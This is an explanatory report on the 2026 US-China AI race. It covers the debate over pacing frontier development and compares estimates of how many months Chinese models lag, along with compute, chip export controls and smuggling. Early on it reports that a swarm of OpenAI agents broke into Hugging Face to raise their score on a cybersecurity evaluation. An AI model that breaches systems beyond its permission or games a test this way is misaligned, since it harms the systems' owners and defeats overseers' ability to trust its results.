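# The United States, China and AI: does a lead in capability reduce the danger of misuse?

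## The argument about slowing down alone

The companies that build the most capable AI models are mostly American, and their closest rivals are Chinese. Many American politicians argue that the United States cannot slow its AI development alone, because China would catch up and the world would be no safer. Some of the companies' executives agree, with qualifications. They reject unilateral restraint, in which one country slows, limits or withholds AI development without a matching commitment from the other.

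### Actors and terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI and Anthropic build the strongest American ones. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto expects other companies, such as Google DeepMind and xAI, to find it hard to catch up. The main Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and Xiaomi. All these companies need compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. The United States tries to limit China's compute through export controls on the sale or rental of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

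Chinese developers often release their models with open weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell access to models that stay on servers they control. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites a Fortune count in which Chinese open models made up 41 per cent of 2025 downloads on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

Misuse means people or governments deliberately using AI to cause harm, such as by attacking computer networks or building a biological weapon. Loss of control means an AI system acting against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot stop. Developers try to prevent misuse with safeguards such as training models to refuse harmful requests, screening requests and answers with programs called classifiers, and restricting access. Safeguards do much less to prevent loss of control, which depends on how a developer trains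 the model.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent handles AI relations with China for President Donald Trump. According to The Standard's *US Treasury secretary could take on AI czar role, source says* (2026), Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September 2026, days before Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, and proposed an AI safety notification mechanism and a dialogue between the two countries.

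### The dispute of September 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Axios reported the remark in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone hold back.

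On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the long first phase of building a model, at both Anthropic and OpenAI. He wrote that the two companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and "gambling with our lives". *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reproduces the post and a reply from Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher still at Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent.

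Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered four days later with the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its next generation, and he had seen from the Hugging Face attack what a more capable swarm with the same faults might do. He proposed pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up, and added that this "does not mean halting model training". A pause had made little sense to him in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers by studying them, but he now thought an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

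His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

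Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead, since beyond that point Chinese projects could pull ahead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) discusses at length the passage where he makes this argument. When CBS asked Amodei whether the United States should slow down if China would not, he replied, "This is the toughest dilemma" (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*).

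Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed the proposal, but Washington mostly did not. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, told CNN on 13 September that Congress could not impose a moratorium "because China will overlap us" (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). He took a softer line on NBC the same day, saying he wanted strict rules that would keep AI under control without stifling American innovation, according to Infobae's *El presidente de la Cámara de Representantes de EEUU alertó* (2026). Trump called the efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). The same article reports the Chinese foreign ministry's objections to the essay.

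Bessent had taken his position before the essay came out. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) quoted his warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. On 15 September he told a House committee that the administration was seeking an "optimal growth rate" that served both innovation and security. He also said that the large laboratories must not capture their regulators (*US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*, Yeni Şafak).

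The two camps agree on more than their language suggests. In his essay, Amodei says he agrees with Bessent about the danger of a Chinese lead, and he calls for tighter chip restrictions. But Trump and Johnson want to preserve the whole American lead, while Amodei thinks the leader may use some of that time. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, he gave the example of a country with a two-year lead, which might use six months of it to make its own systems safe. He said there would be no good options if the two sides were evenly matched.

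### Four premises

Laid out in steps, the case against unilateral restraint runs as follows:

1. Chinese developers are close behind American ones.
2. They would keep their speed if the Americans slowed down.
3. People and governments would misuse Chinese models more than American ones, or Chinese developers would guard them less.
4. American restraint would therefore raise the total danger.

Johnson's remark on CNN depends only on the claims about closeness and speed. Bessent told the House committee that it matters whether "the good guys or the bad guys" have AI, which is a claim about conduct. Amodei gives the fullest version of the argument, writing that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", and that even if they escape those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily. In a CNN interview reported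 in Mint's *'World has to work together...'*, he said that going too slowly would put "the wrong people" in charge and make it very likely that things go wrong.

The claim about total danger is listed as a conclusion, but it needs its own support. Suppose a slowdown lowers the danger from American models by an amount *a*, because developers gain time to test and correct them, and raises the danger from China by an amount *c*. The argument requires *c* to be larger than *a*, but China's position and conduct don't determine the size of *a*.

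The claim that *c* is above zero is also less obvious than it sounds. If an American slowdown does not change how fast Chinese developers move, their best model of 2028 will be just as capable as it would have been otherwise. Its misuse will be worse only if an American lead would have limited it. A lead could do so if stronger American models defended against misuse, if American military power deterred Beijing from it, or if customers chose a better American model over a poorly guarded Chinese one. The argument therefore depends on a lead giving protection, an assumption that Johnson and Trump did not state.

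**Is China close behind?** Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and accepts that the United States cannot simply stop, notes that a country can be ahead in benchmark scores and behind in robotics, manufacturing or adoption. He would count only a difference in what one side can do to the other, such as a Chinese system for cyberattacks that American defences could not detect. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. The usual evidence is test scores and release dates, from which the research organisation Epoch derives an average lag of about seven months. These figures are relevant only to whether China is close behind, not to the argument's other three premises.

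**Would China keep its speed?** The opposing case is that Chinese developers depend on American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. They can train on the outputs of American models (distillation), copy published methods, buy training data after its price has fallen, or steal. Together, these are called fast following. Suppose fast following is worth six months of progress, and American companies hold back each new model for an additional six months. Chinese developers then lose about six months of fresh material, and the gap may hardly change.

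If that is right, Amodei's rule is too strict, because it assumes the leader's pace does not affect the follower's. The relevant evidence is comparisons of compute and estimates of how much Chinese models depend on American ones. Release dates cannot settle the question, because a follower could be seven months behind whether it advances independently or by building on the leader's work.

**Would Chinese models do more harm?** Critics of this premise reply that a lead does not stop misuse. Amodei (2026) partly supports them in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a sequel to his essay. He writes that whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. This applies to the leader's model as much as to the follower's. A criminal who can get past the safeguards on an American model has the strongest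 tool available, so the American lead does not protect against him. If a Chinese developer publishes its model's weights, the American lead only delays the criminal's access to the same capability.

On the separate question of misuse by governments, Bauschard objects that military power takes more than a good model, since drones need minerals, factories, energy and trained units. He also complains that Amodei fears AI will escape human control but assumes that China's AI will obey Beijing. This is only partly fair, because the passage Bauschard quotes covers both possibilities. Amodei's worry extends beyond China, and he told CBS that any single government could abuse the technology. Testing the premise about harm requires records of actual crimes, safety tests of Chinese and American models, the text and enforcement of Chinese rules, and evidence of how both states behave.

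**Would total danger rise?** One reply is that racing itself creates danger, which the simple comparison of *a* and *c* leaves out. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report which warned that, if Beijing believed American companies were nearing human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became lasting. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly argues that the aggressive American approach risks a conflict and sets back any global framework for AI safety. Amodei concedes part of this in his sequel, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

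People who favour slowing down also disagree about the size of *a*. Amodei believes that with the right choices developers can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this outcome more than he argues for it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. He accepts that China is close, but concludes that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, use the pause to show Beijing that it is serious, and try very hard to negotiate. He would resume research only if that failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. Formal models of races, earlier cases in which one country held back, and forecasts of what would be lost by slowing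 down all bear on this premise. They are weaker evidence than a test score, because none of them is a direct observation of the event in question.

### Four kinds of restraint

Much of the quarrel comes from people using "slowing down" for four different policies.

When Johnson spoke of a moratorium, he meant stopping training. Amodei rejects this in his sequel as "both infeasible and undesirable". A stop can also delay capabilities by much less than its own length. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, modelled a six-week delay to one pretraining run while other research continued. It found that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, which is probably a slight underestimate.

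*Limiting inputs* means that developers keep training with fewer resources. A government might cap the compute they spend on AI research, or restrict the use of AI to do that research. Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly stronger model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. His figures have wide uncertainty and come from a model built by his own group, which wants a longer wait. The premise about Chinese speed matters most for limits on inputs, because they do slow the leader.

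*Delaying release* means that a company keeps developing models but holds each new one back longer for testing. ChinaTalk's article does not call this pacing, because capability keeps growing inside the company. The delay gives the public more time before criminals can try the model, and it gives Chinese developers less to learn from. The risk that a model escapes control inside the company remains.

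*Restricting access* means choosing who may use a model after its release. Chhabra (2025) told a United States Senate committee on behalf of Anthropic that the company had barred use from China and, since September 2025, use by majority Chinese-owned firms anywhere. A developer loses customers under such a rule, but its research does not slow.

Export controls often come up in the same debate, although they restrain China rather than the United States. Anthropic has argued in a policy paper that democracies must lead and that compute is the most important ingredient of frontier models. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, since its Chinese competitors need the same chips. Bessent also wants to keep advanced chips from China, and he calls distillation a polite word for stealing. Yet *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (Revell, 2026)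 reports that in the same week he asked Congress for more open American models. Those models may win users away from Chinese ones, but if their weights are open, Chinese developers can download them too.

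## How far behind Chinese models are

During 2026, analysts put the best Chinese models a couple of weeks, four months or eight months behind the best American ones, and some said the gap had closed. They were often looking at the same models, but they disagreed because they used different tests and different methods of converting scores into a time lag.

### From test scores to months

A lag is the number of months since the leader first reached the capability that the follower has now. A gap in points is the difference between their scores on the same day. Converting that gap into a lag requires an assumption about how fast scores rise.

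Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) into one scale, on which OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. In the scores that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026, the best Chinese model is Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, with 157.33 points. The best American model is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, with 162.48.

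The first American model to reach K3's score of 157.33 was GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 158.55 on 5 March. GPT-5.3 Codex had fallen short on 5 February, with 156.22. K3's lag is therefore the 180 days from 5 March to 1 September, or 5.9 months.

Another way to estimate the lag is to convert the point gap into time. K3 scores 5.15 points below Fable 5, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the gap equals 0.37 years, or 4.4 months.

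The answers differ mainly because a lag grows every day, while a point gap changes only when somebody releases a better model. Nobody did so between K3's release and 1 September, so the gap stayed at 5.15 points while the lag grew by 47 days. On K3's release day the lag was also 4.4 months, but the two methods matched by coincidence. Scores rise in jumps, so the methods agree only when the leading model's score happens to be in the right place relative to the trend. Epoch's trend line was at 163.39 on 16 July, almost a point above Fable 5, and K3 was 5.2 months behind that line.

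The methods' estimates can differ by more than this. In a separate comparison of open-weight and closed models, Epoch AI reports that the open ones have trailed by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would equal nearly seven months.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for K3 runs from 154.74 to 159.70. American models passed the bottom of that range in December 2025 and the top in April 2026, so K3's lag on its release day could have been from 2.8 to 7.1 months, even if every American score were exact.

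A lag is also backward-looking, but a country considering a slowdown needs to know its catch-up time, meaning how many months it would stay ahead if it stopped completely. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated both in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, putting K3's lag at 4.4 to 5.3 months. To estimate the catch-up time, scaling01 extended the trend of Chinese scores to the level of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 without releasing it to the public. The projected trend reaches that level in March 2027, 11 months after the launch, with a range of about 9 to 14 months.

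The projection used a preliminary score for K3 and a score for Mythos that scaling01 had to infer from Anthropic's own version of the index. It also assumes that Chinese developers would keep their pace with no new American models to learn from, which ChinaTalk doubts. Even so, if catch-up time is about twice the lag, the usual figures understate how much time democracies have under Amodei's rule that they can slow down only by as much as they lead.

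### Epoch's and CAISI's estimates

Luke Emberson published the seven-month average in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in January 2026. It covers the period since 2023, during which the lag ranged from four to 14 months. According to Epoch AI, he took the best Chinese score on each day and counted back to the last day when the leading American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which was then 14 months old.

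The seven-month lag is an average over all days, including the long waits between Chinese releases. The lag is lowest on the day a new Chinese model is released, so comparing that day's lag with the average will nearly always make China appear to be catching up. It is fairer to compare one release day with another. The table applies Emberson's rule to every Chinese model that set a national record in 2026, using Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September.

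| Chinese model | Release (2026) | Score | First clearly better American model | Lag on release day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January | 148.22 | GPT-5 (7 August 2025) | 5.7 months |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 31 March | 149.37 | Gemini 3 Pro (18 November 2025) | 4.4 months |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April | 150.85 | Gemini 3 Pro (18 November 2025) | 4.6 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 151.00 | Gemini 3 Pro (18 November 2025) | 5.0 months |
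| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May | 153.55 | GPT-5.2 Pro (11 December 2025) | 5.2 months |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 157.33 | GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March 2026) | 4.4 months |

Kimi K3 attracted far more attention than the other five, but on this measure it was about as far behind as they were. The measured gap is sensitive to small changes in the rule and to revisions of the scores. Without the one-point tolerance, Qwen 3.6 Plus would be 7.8 months behind, because GPT-5, released the previous August, scored a fraction of a point higher. On the September scores, DeepSeek-R1 was only five weeks behind when it appeared in January 2025. That is less than Emberson's minimum of four months, presumably because Epoch has since rescored some of the models involved.

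The United States government produces its own estimates through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five areas: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the nine were not public, so developers could not easily have trained on them.

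To combine the results, CAISI used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. The software estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded successes and failures, and CAISI gives each of the five areas equal weight. CAISI then rescales abilities so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten.

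DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale, against 999 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times those of DeepSeek's model. On a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed in about 93 per cent of attempts. The American model closest in score to DeepSeek's was GPT-5, released about eight months before it.

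The next Chinese model that CAISI tested, GLM-5.2, did somewhat better. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, released it in June, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts it level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. There is no comparable figure for Kimi K3. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested only its cyber skills, which were well behind those of the leading American models (*Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Epoch's score is better evidence of K3's overall position.

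### How a near-tie and an eight-month lag can both be true

By contrast, Stanford University's AI Index 2026, an annual survey of the field, found the top American model ahead by 2.7 per cent and called the gap "effectively closed".

The figure rests on Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like the Elo ratings of chess players. If one model has *d* points more than another, voters should prefer it with probability

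P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

With a difference of 25 points, the stronger model wins about 54 of every 100 comparisons, an advantage most users would not notice.

The percentage lead means less than the win rate, because the zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary. If the leader has 1,500 points, a lead of 2.7 per cent is about 40 points, or a win rate of 56 per cent. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the win rate would stay the same, but the lead would shrink to 1.6 per cent.

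Two models can nearly tie in votes even when one is much more capable, because most people ask for things that both can do. If 90 out of 100 questions are easy enough for both models, the votes on those depend on style and split evenly, giving the stronger model 45 wins. If it also wins nine of the ten hard questions, it ends up with 54 wins, the same as with a 25-point lead, despite being far better at the hard questions. CAISI's tests contain a much larger share of hard tasks.

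DeepSeek V4 Pro's results show the same pattern. On three sets of competition mathematics, it scored between 96 and 97 per cent, and GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. Scores this high leave little room for a better model to pull ahead. On ARC-AGI-2, which tests abstract reasoning with unfamiliar puzzles, DeepSeek's model solved 46 per cent and GPT-5.5 solved 79.

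So the AI Index is evidence about what ordinary users would notice, which matters for market share. Someone worried about difficult cyberattacks or automated research should give more weight to the harder tests.

Kimi K3 set off the same argument in July. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, reported that K3 came first in Arena's ranking for code and third on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" that Chinese models were six to eight months behind. His report was titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*.

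On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 calculated a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months for K3, about a third of the lag on Epoch's index. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis score, and K3 is good at those. It was weak at FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. K3 had come close to the frontier in coding, which is a much narrower achievement than having "caught up in frontier AI".

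### Disputes over measurement

**Self-reported scores.** DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models that were two months old. CAISI put the gap at eight months, and the six-month difference comes from the choice of tests. Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent work, and none tested cyber skills, biology or chemistry.

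Developers have financial reasons to tune their models for the benchmarks that investors watch. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that benchmark results directly affect Zhipu's share price, but adds that mild tuning is standard at many companies, some of which buy training data for benchmarks where they are behind. American companies' scores deserve the same suspicion as Chinese companies' scores.

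**Undisclosed benchmarks.** To counter tuning, CAISI uses PortBench, a private test in which a model must rewrite a software tool in another programming language. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 per cent on it and Opus 4.6 scored 60. The two were much closer on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software engineering, where they scored 74 and 79. OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 mini shows a similar drop to DeepSeek's, from 73 on the public test to 41 on PortBench. PortBench may therefore be harder for cheaper models from any country, and DeepSeek's drop does not by itself show that it was trained for the public test.

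Because PortBench is secret, outsiders cannot check whether it is a sensible test. CAISI reduces this concern somewhat by choosing its benchmarks before seeing the results. It also reproduced some of the developers' published scores to check its own set-up for mistakes. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, it used the prompt Zhipu recommends; without it, scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower.

CAISI is part of the US government department that administers the export controls, and a comfortable American lead would help that department show that its controls work. Epoch's scores provide an independent check. Epoch gives DeepSeek V4 Pro 149.24 points and GPT-5 150.00, so it matches DeepSeek V4 Pro with the same American model as CAISI does. It gives GLM-5.2 152.02, slightly below GPT-5.2's 153.31, which means that CAISI rated GLM-5.2 slightly more favorably than Epoch did. There is no sign of bias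 in CAISI's rating of either model.

CAISI's choice of model is easier to criticise. It described V4 Pro as the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and used it to estimate how far the whole Chinese frontier lagged. On Epoch's scores, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 were both stronger, and both had come out earlier in April. Kimi K2.6 was five months behind on its release day. Much of the difference between "about eight months" and "about five" therefore comes from measuring different companies' models, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6.

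Companies can hold finished models back for internal use, so release dates do not show when a model was finished. A forum post from the spring, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models is < 2 months*, compared Kimi K2.6 from April with Opus 4.6 from February and got a gap of under two months. It then raised the estimate to about six months because Anthropic already had Mythos in February.

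Mythos changes the point gap more than it changes the lag. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had a version of the model from 24 February 2026. Counting from then, instead of from the release of GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March, adds nine days to Kimi K3's lag. The time each side usually holds a finished model before release matters more. The blogger guesses that longer safety testing in the United States could add a month to the lag. Nobody outside the companies can check this, but comparing release dates probably understates the American lead.

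Writers often quote figures for open-weight models as though they described China. In January, Epoch AI called the open-model gap and the Chinese gap closely similar, since nearly all leading Chinese models had open weights. The substitution is becoming less reliable. Alibaba offered Qwen 3.6 Plus, which briefly held the Chinese record, only through its servers, so a survey of open models would have missed it. Zhipu delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risks, according to the subtitle of *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. An estimate based on open models can therefore make Chinese developers look further behind than they are.

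### Whether the gap is widening

Two reports from autumn 2026 disagree about whether Chinese models are catching up. In the first week of October, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) described a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that put the best Chinese model 3 per cent behind, the smallest gap so far. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* warned of a gap of up to nine months.

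Bloomberg Intelligence measures the gap between Chinese and American models with LiveBench, a set of questions, puzzles and tasks. The gap was 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June, after averaging 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. In September, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 points and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4.

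The gap has probably narrowed for the skills that LiveBench covers, but the percentage exaggerates how much. Scores cannot go above 100, so the leader has less room to pull away as scores rise. DeepSeek's model fell 18.9 points short of 100 and Anthropic's fell 16.6 short, so DeepSeek's missed 14 per cent more points. Chinese models also look weaker in the ranking than in the scores, since they took only three of the top 15 places.

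The nine-month gap reported in Tom's Hardware is a projection, not a test result. The article starts from a September estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that open-weight models were three to six months behind the frontier. It projects a gap of nine months if tighter chip rules and new barriers to distillation slow Chinese developers further. Mozilla's estimate is also for open-weight models, which makes it a doubtful basis for a claim about China as a whole.

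The same article gives November scores on the Artificial Analysis index: 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model. In August, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported 60 for both Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, against 63 for Claude Opus 5. The two sets of scores aren't comparable, because Artificial Analysis changed its method in between, adding tests on which Chinese models did worse. The drop from 60 to 47 therefore doesn't mean that Moonshot's newer Kimi model is less capable than its older one. The November scores show a clear American lead on the new tests, but not how much of that lead has opened up since August.

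Epoch put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware. This is the most useful figure from the autumn, though it is second-hand. The gap is close to Epoch's long-run average. It is longer than the release-day lags of the spring and summer, but GLM-5.3 may not have been the best Chinese model when Epoch compared the two.

Even the longer trends differ between indexes. In July, scaling01 extended the trend lines for both countries and found that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on Epoch's.

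The record therefore supports a steady lag of about four and a half to six months, measured on Chinese release days, through July 2026. It does not firmly establish whether the lag has grown or shrunk since then. Even an accurate measurement of nine months would not prove that the gap was widening. American models passed Kimi K3's level on 5 March, so if China had released nothing better, the lag would have reached 8.9 months by the end of November even if both countries had kept improving at the same rates. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in that time, but Epoch or CAISI would have to score it on the same scale as K3 to distinguish a widening gap from an ordinary wait between releases.

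## What chips and researchers contribute to the lead

A lag of about five months is surprisingly short, given that American developers have far more chips than Chinese developers. Estimates of their advantage range from five to 50 times, mostly because people count different things.

### How much compute each side has

The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, written before 2026, compared whole countries and estimated that the United States had about five times China's compute. But a frontier model has to be trained by a single company, and no company controls all its country's chips. By the same estimate, Google had about 15 per cent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 per cent and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. On those figures, China could match OpenAI without new chips if Beijing pooled two-thirds of the country's compute in a single project. In the group's scenario this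 pooling began in 2026, but in November 2026 Moonshot was still renting chips on its own.

Later comparisons between developers give larger ratios. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu together, and that OpenAI spent even more. MiniMax and Zhipu are startups, and the comparison leaves out richer Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance. The October Hindustan Times article *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* makes the broader claim that each American technology giant has a larger number of advanced chips than all its Chinese competitors combined.

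The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the ratio of American to Chinese compute at about 16 to 1. ChinaTalk describes this as a comparison of the leading developers, including the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and publishes on AI risk, describes it as a comparison of the two countries. ChinaTalk's version is the relevant one for judging who has the best model, and it is easier to reconcile with the older estimate of a fivefold national advantage.

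80,000 Hours says the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, but expects about two-thirds of Chinese compute to come from American chips by the end of 2027. If Chinese-made chips supply only a third of the compute Chinese companies use, the 50-fold gap in production becomes a gap of about 17-fold in use, close to IFP's number. This is a rough check, since American chips also go to other countries and a year's production is not the total stock of chips.

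The number of data centres is a less informative measure, because most of the world's data centres do ordinary computing. The United States has 5,427, over ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford's AI Index, as reported by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Chinese developers are short of chips but not electricity, in which China has the advantage. China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, while the United States added 54, according to SAN's *The US is winning the AI race*.

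### Where Chinese developers get their chips

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips. Matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C, according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Silicon UK's *Chinese Companies Showcase AI Advancements* reported in July 2025 that a Huawei cluster of 384 chips beat a 72-chip Nvidia system on some measures. Large clusters also use more electricity, which China can supply, and make it harder to divide the work among the chips. RAND adds that no Chinese company can yet match Nvidia's software and networking.

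Huawei's bigger problem is making enough chips. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor very quickly. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of this memory in December 2024 through its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). According to 80,000 Hours, Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16 per cent of its 2026 AI chips and relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes for the rest. Part of what looks like domestic production therefore depends on foreign memory that Huawei may not be able to replace.

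**Permitted imports.** BIS first restricted the sale of advanced chips in October 2022. A year later it tightened the technical limits and required licences for exports to more countries, to stop companies from passing chips on to China, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* partly relaxed these controls. It replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip, and its equivalents. Under one condition in the Federal Register, a seller may ship to China and Macau no more than half as much of the product as it ships to American customers.

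TIME cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, that the rule could still allow China to import more than twice as many H200s as the chips its own manufacturers would make in 2026. But Chinese customs officials initially blocked the imports, and Beijing told its AI companies to hold off in order to protect China's chip industry, so the country's shortage was partly Beijing's choice. Chinese companies instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. These cards, which people normally use for gaming and design, fall just under the American limits.

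Nobody has a reliable total for smuggled chips. In one case, smugglers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand and moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips. By comparison, Moonshot's plan to rent chips in one Indonesian data centre was worth $150 million. Some restricted chips certainly arrive. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that B300s, among Nvidia's newest chips, turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom.

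Enforcement seems to reduce smuggling. After Washington threatened to limit Malaysia's chip supply, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80 per cent. Some of that trade may have moved to other routes, so smuggling could have fallen by less.

80,000 Hours calls renting chips abroad the biggest channel through which Chinese companies get access to them. A Chinese company can train a model on rented chips, and for years American rules did not clearly stop it from renting them outside China. The October 2023 controls banned exports to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but did not say whether this covered selling time on the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres then grew quickly in neighbouring countries. In January 2025 the chip analyst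 Dylan Patel said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle and Google, and that Malaysia had built about three gigawatts of capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

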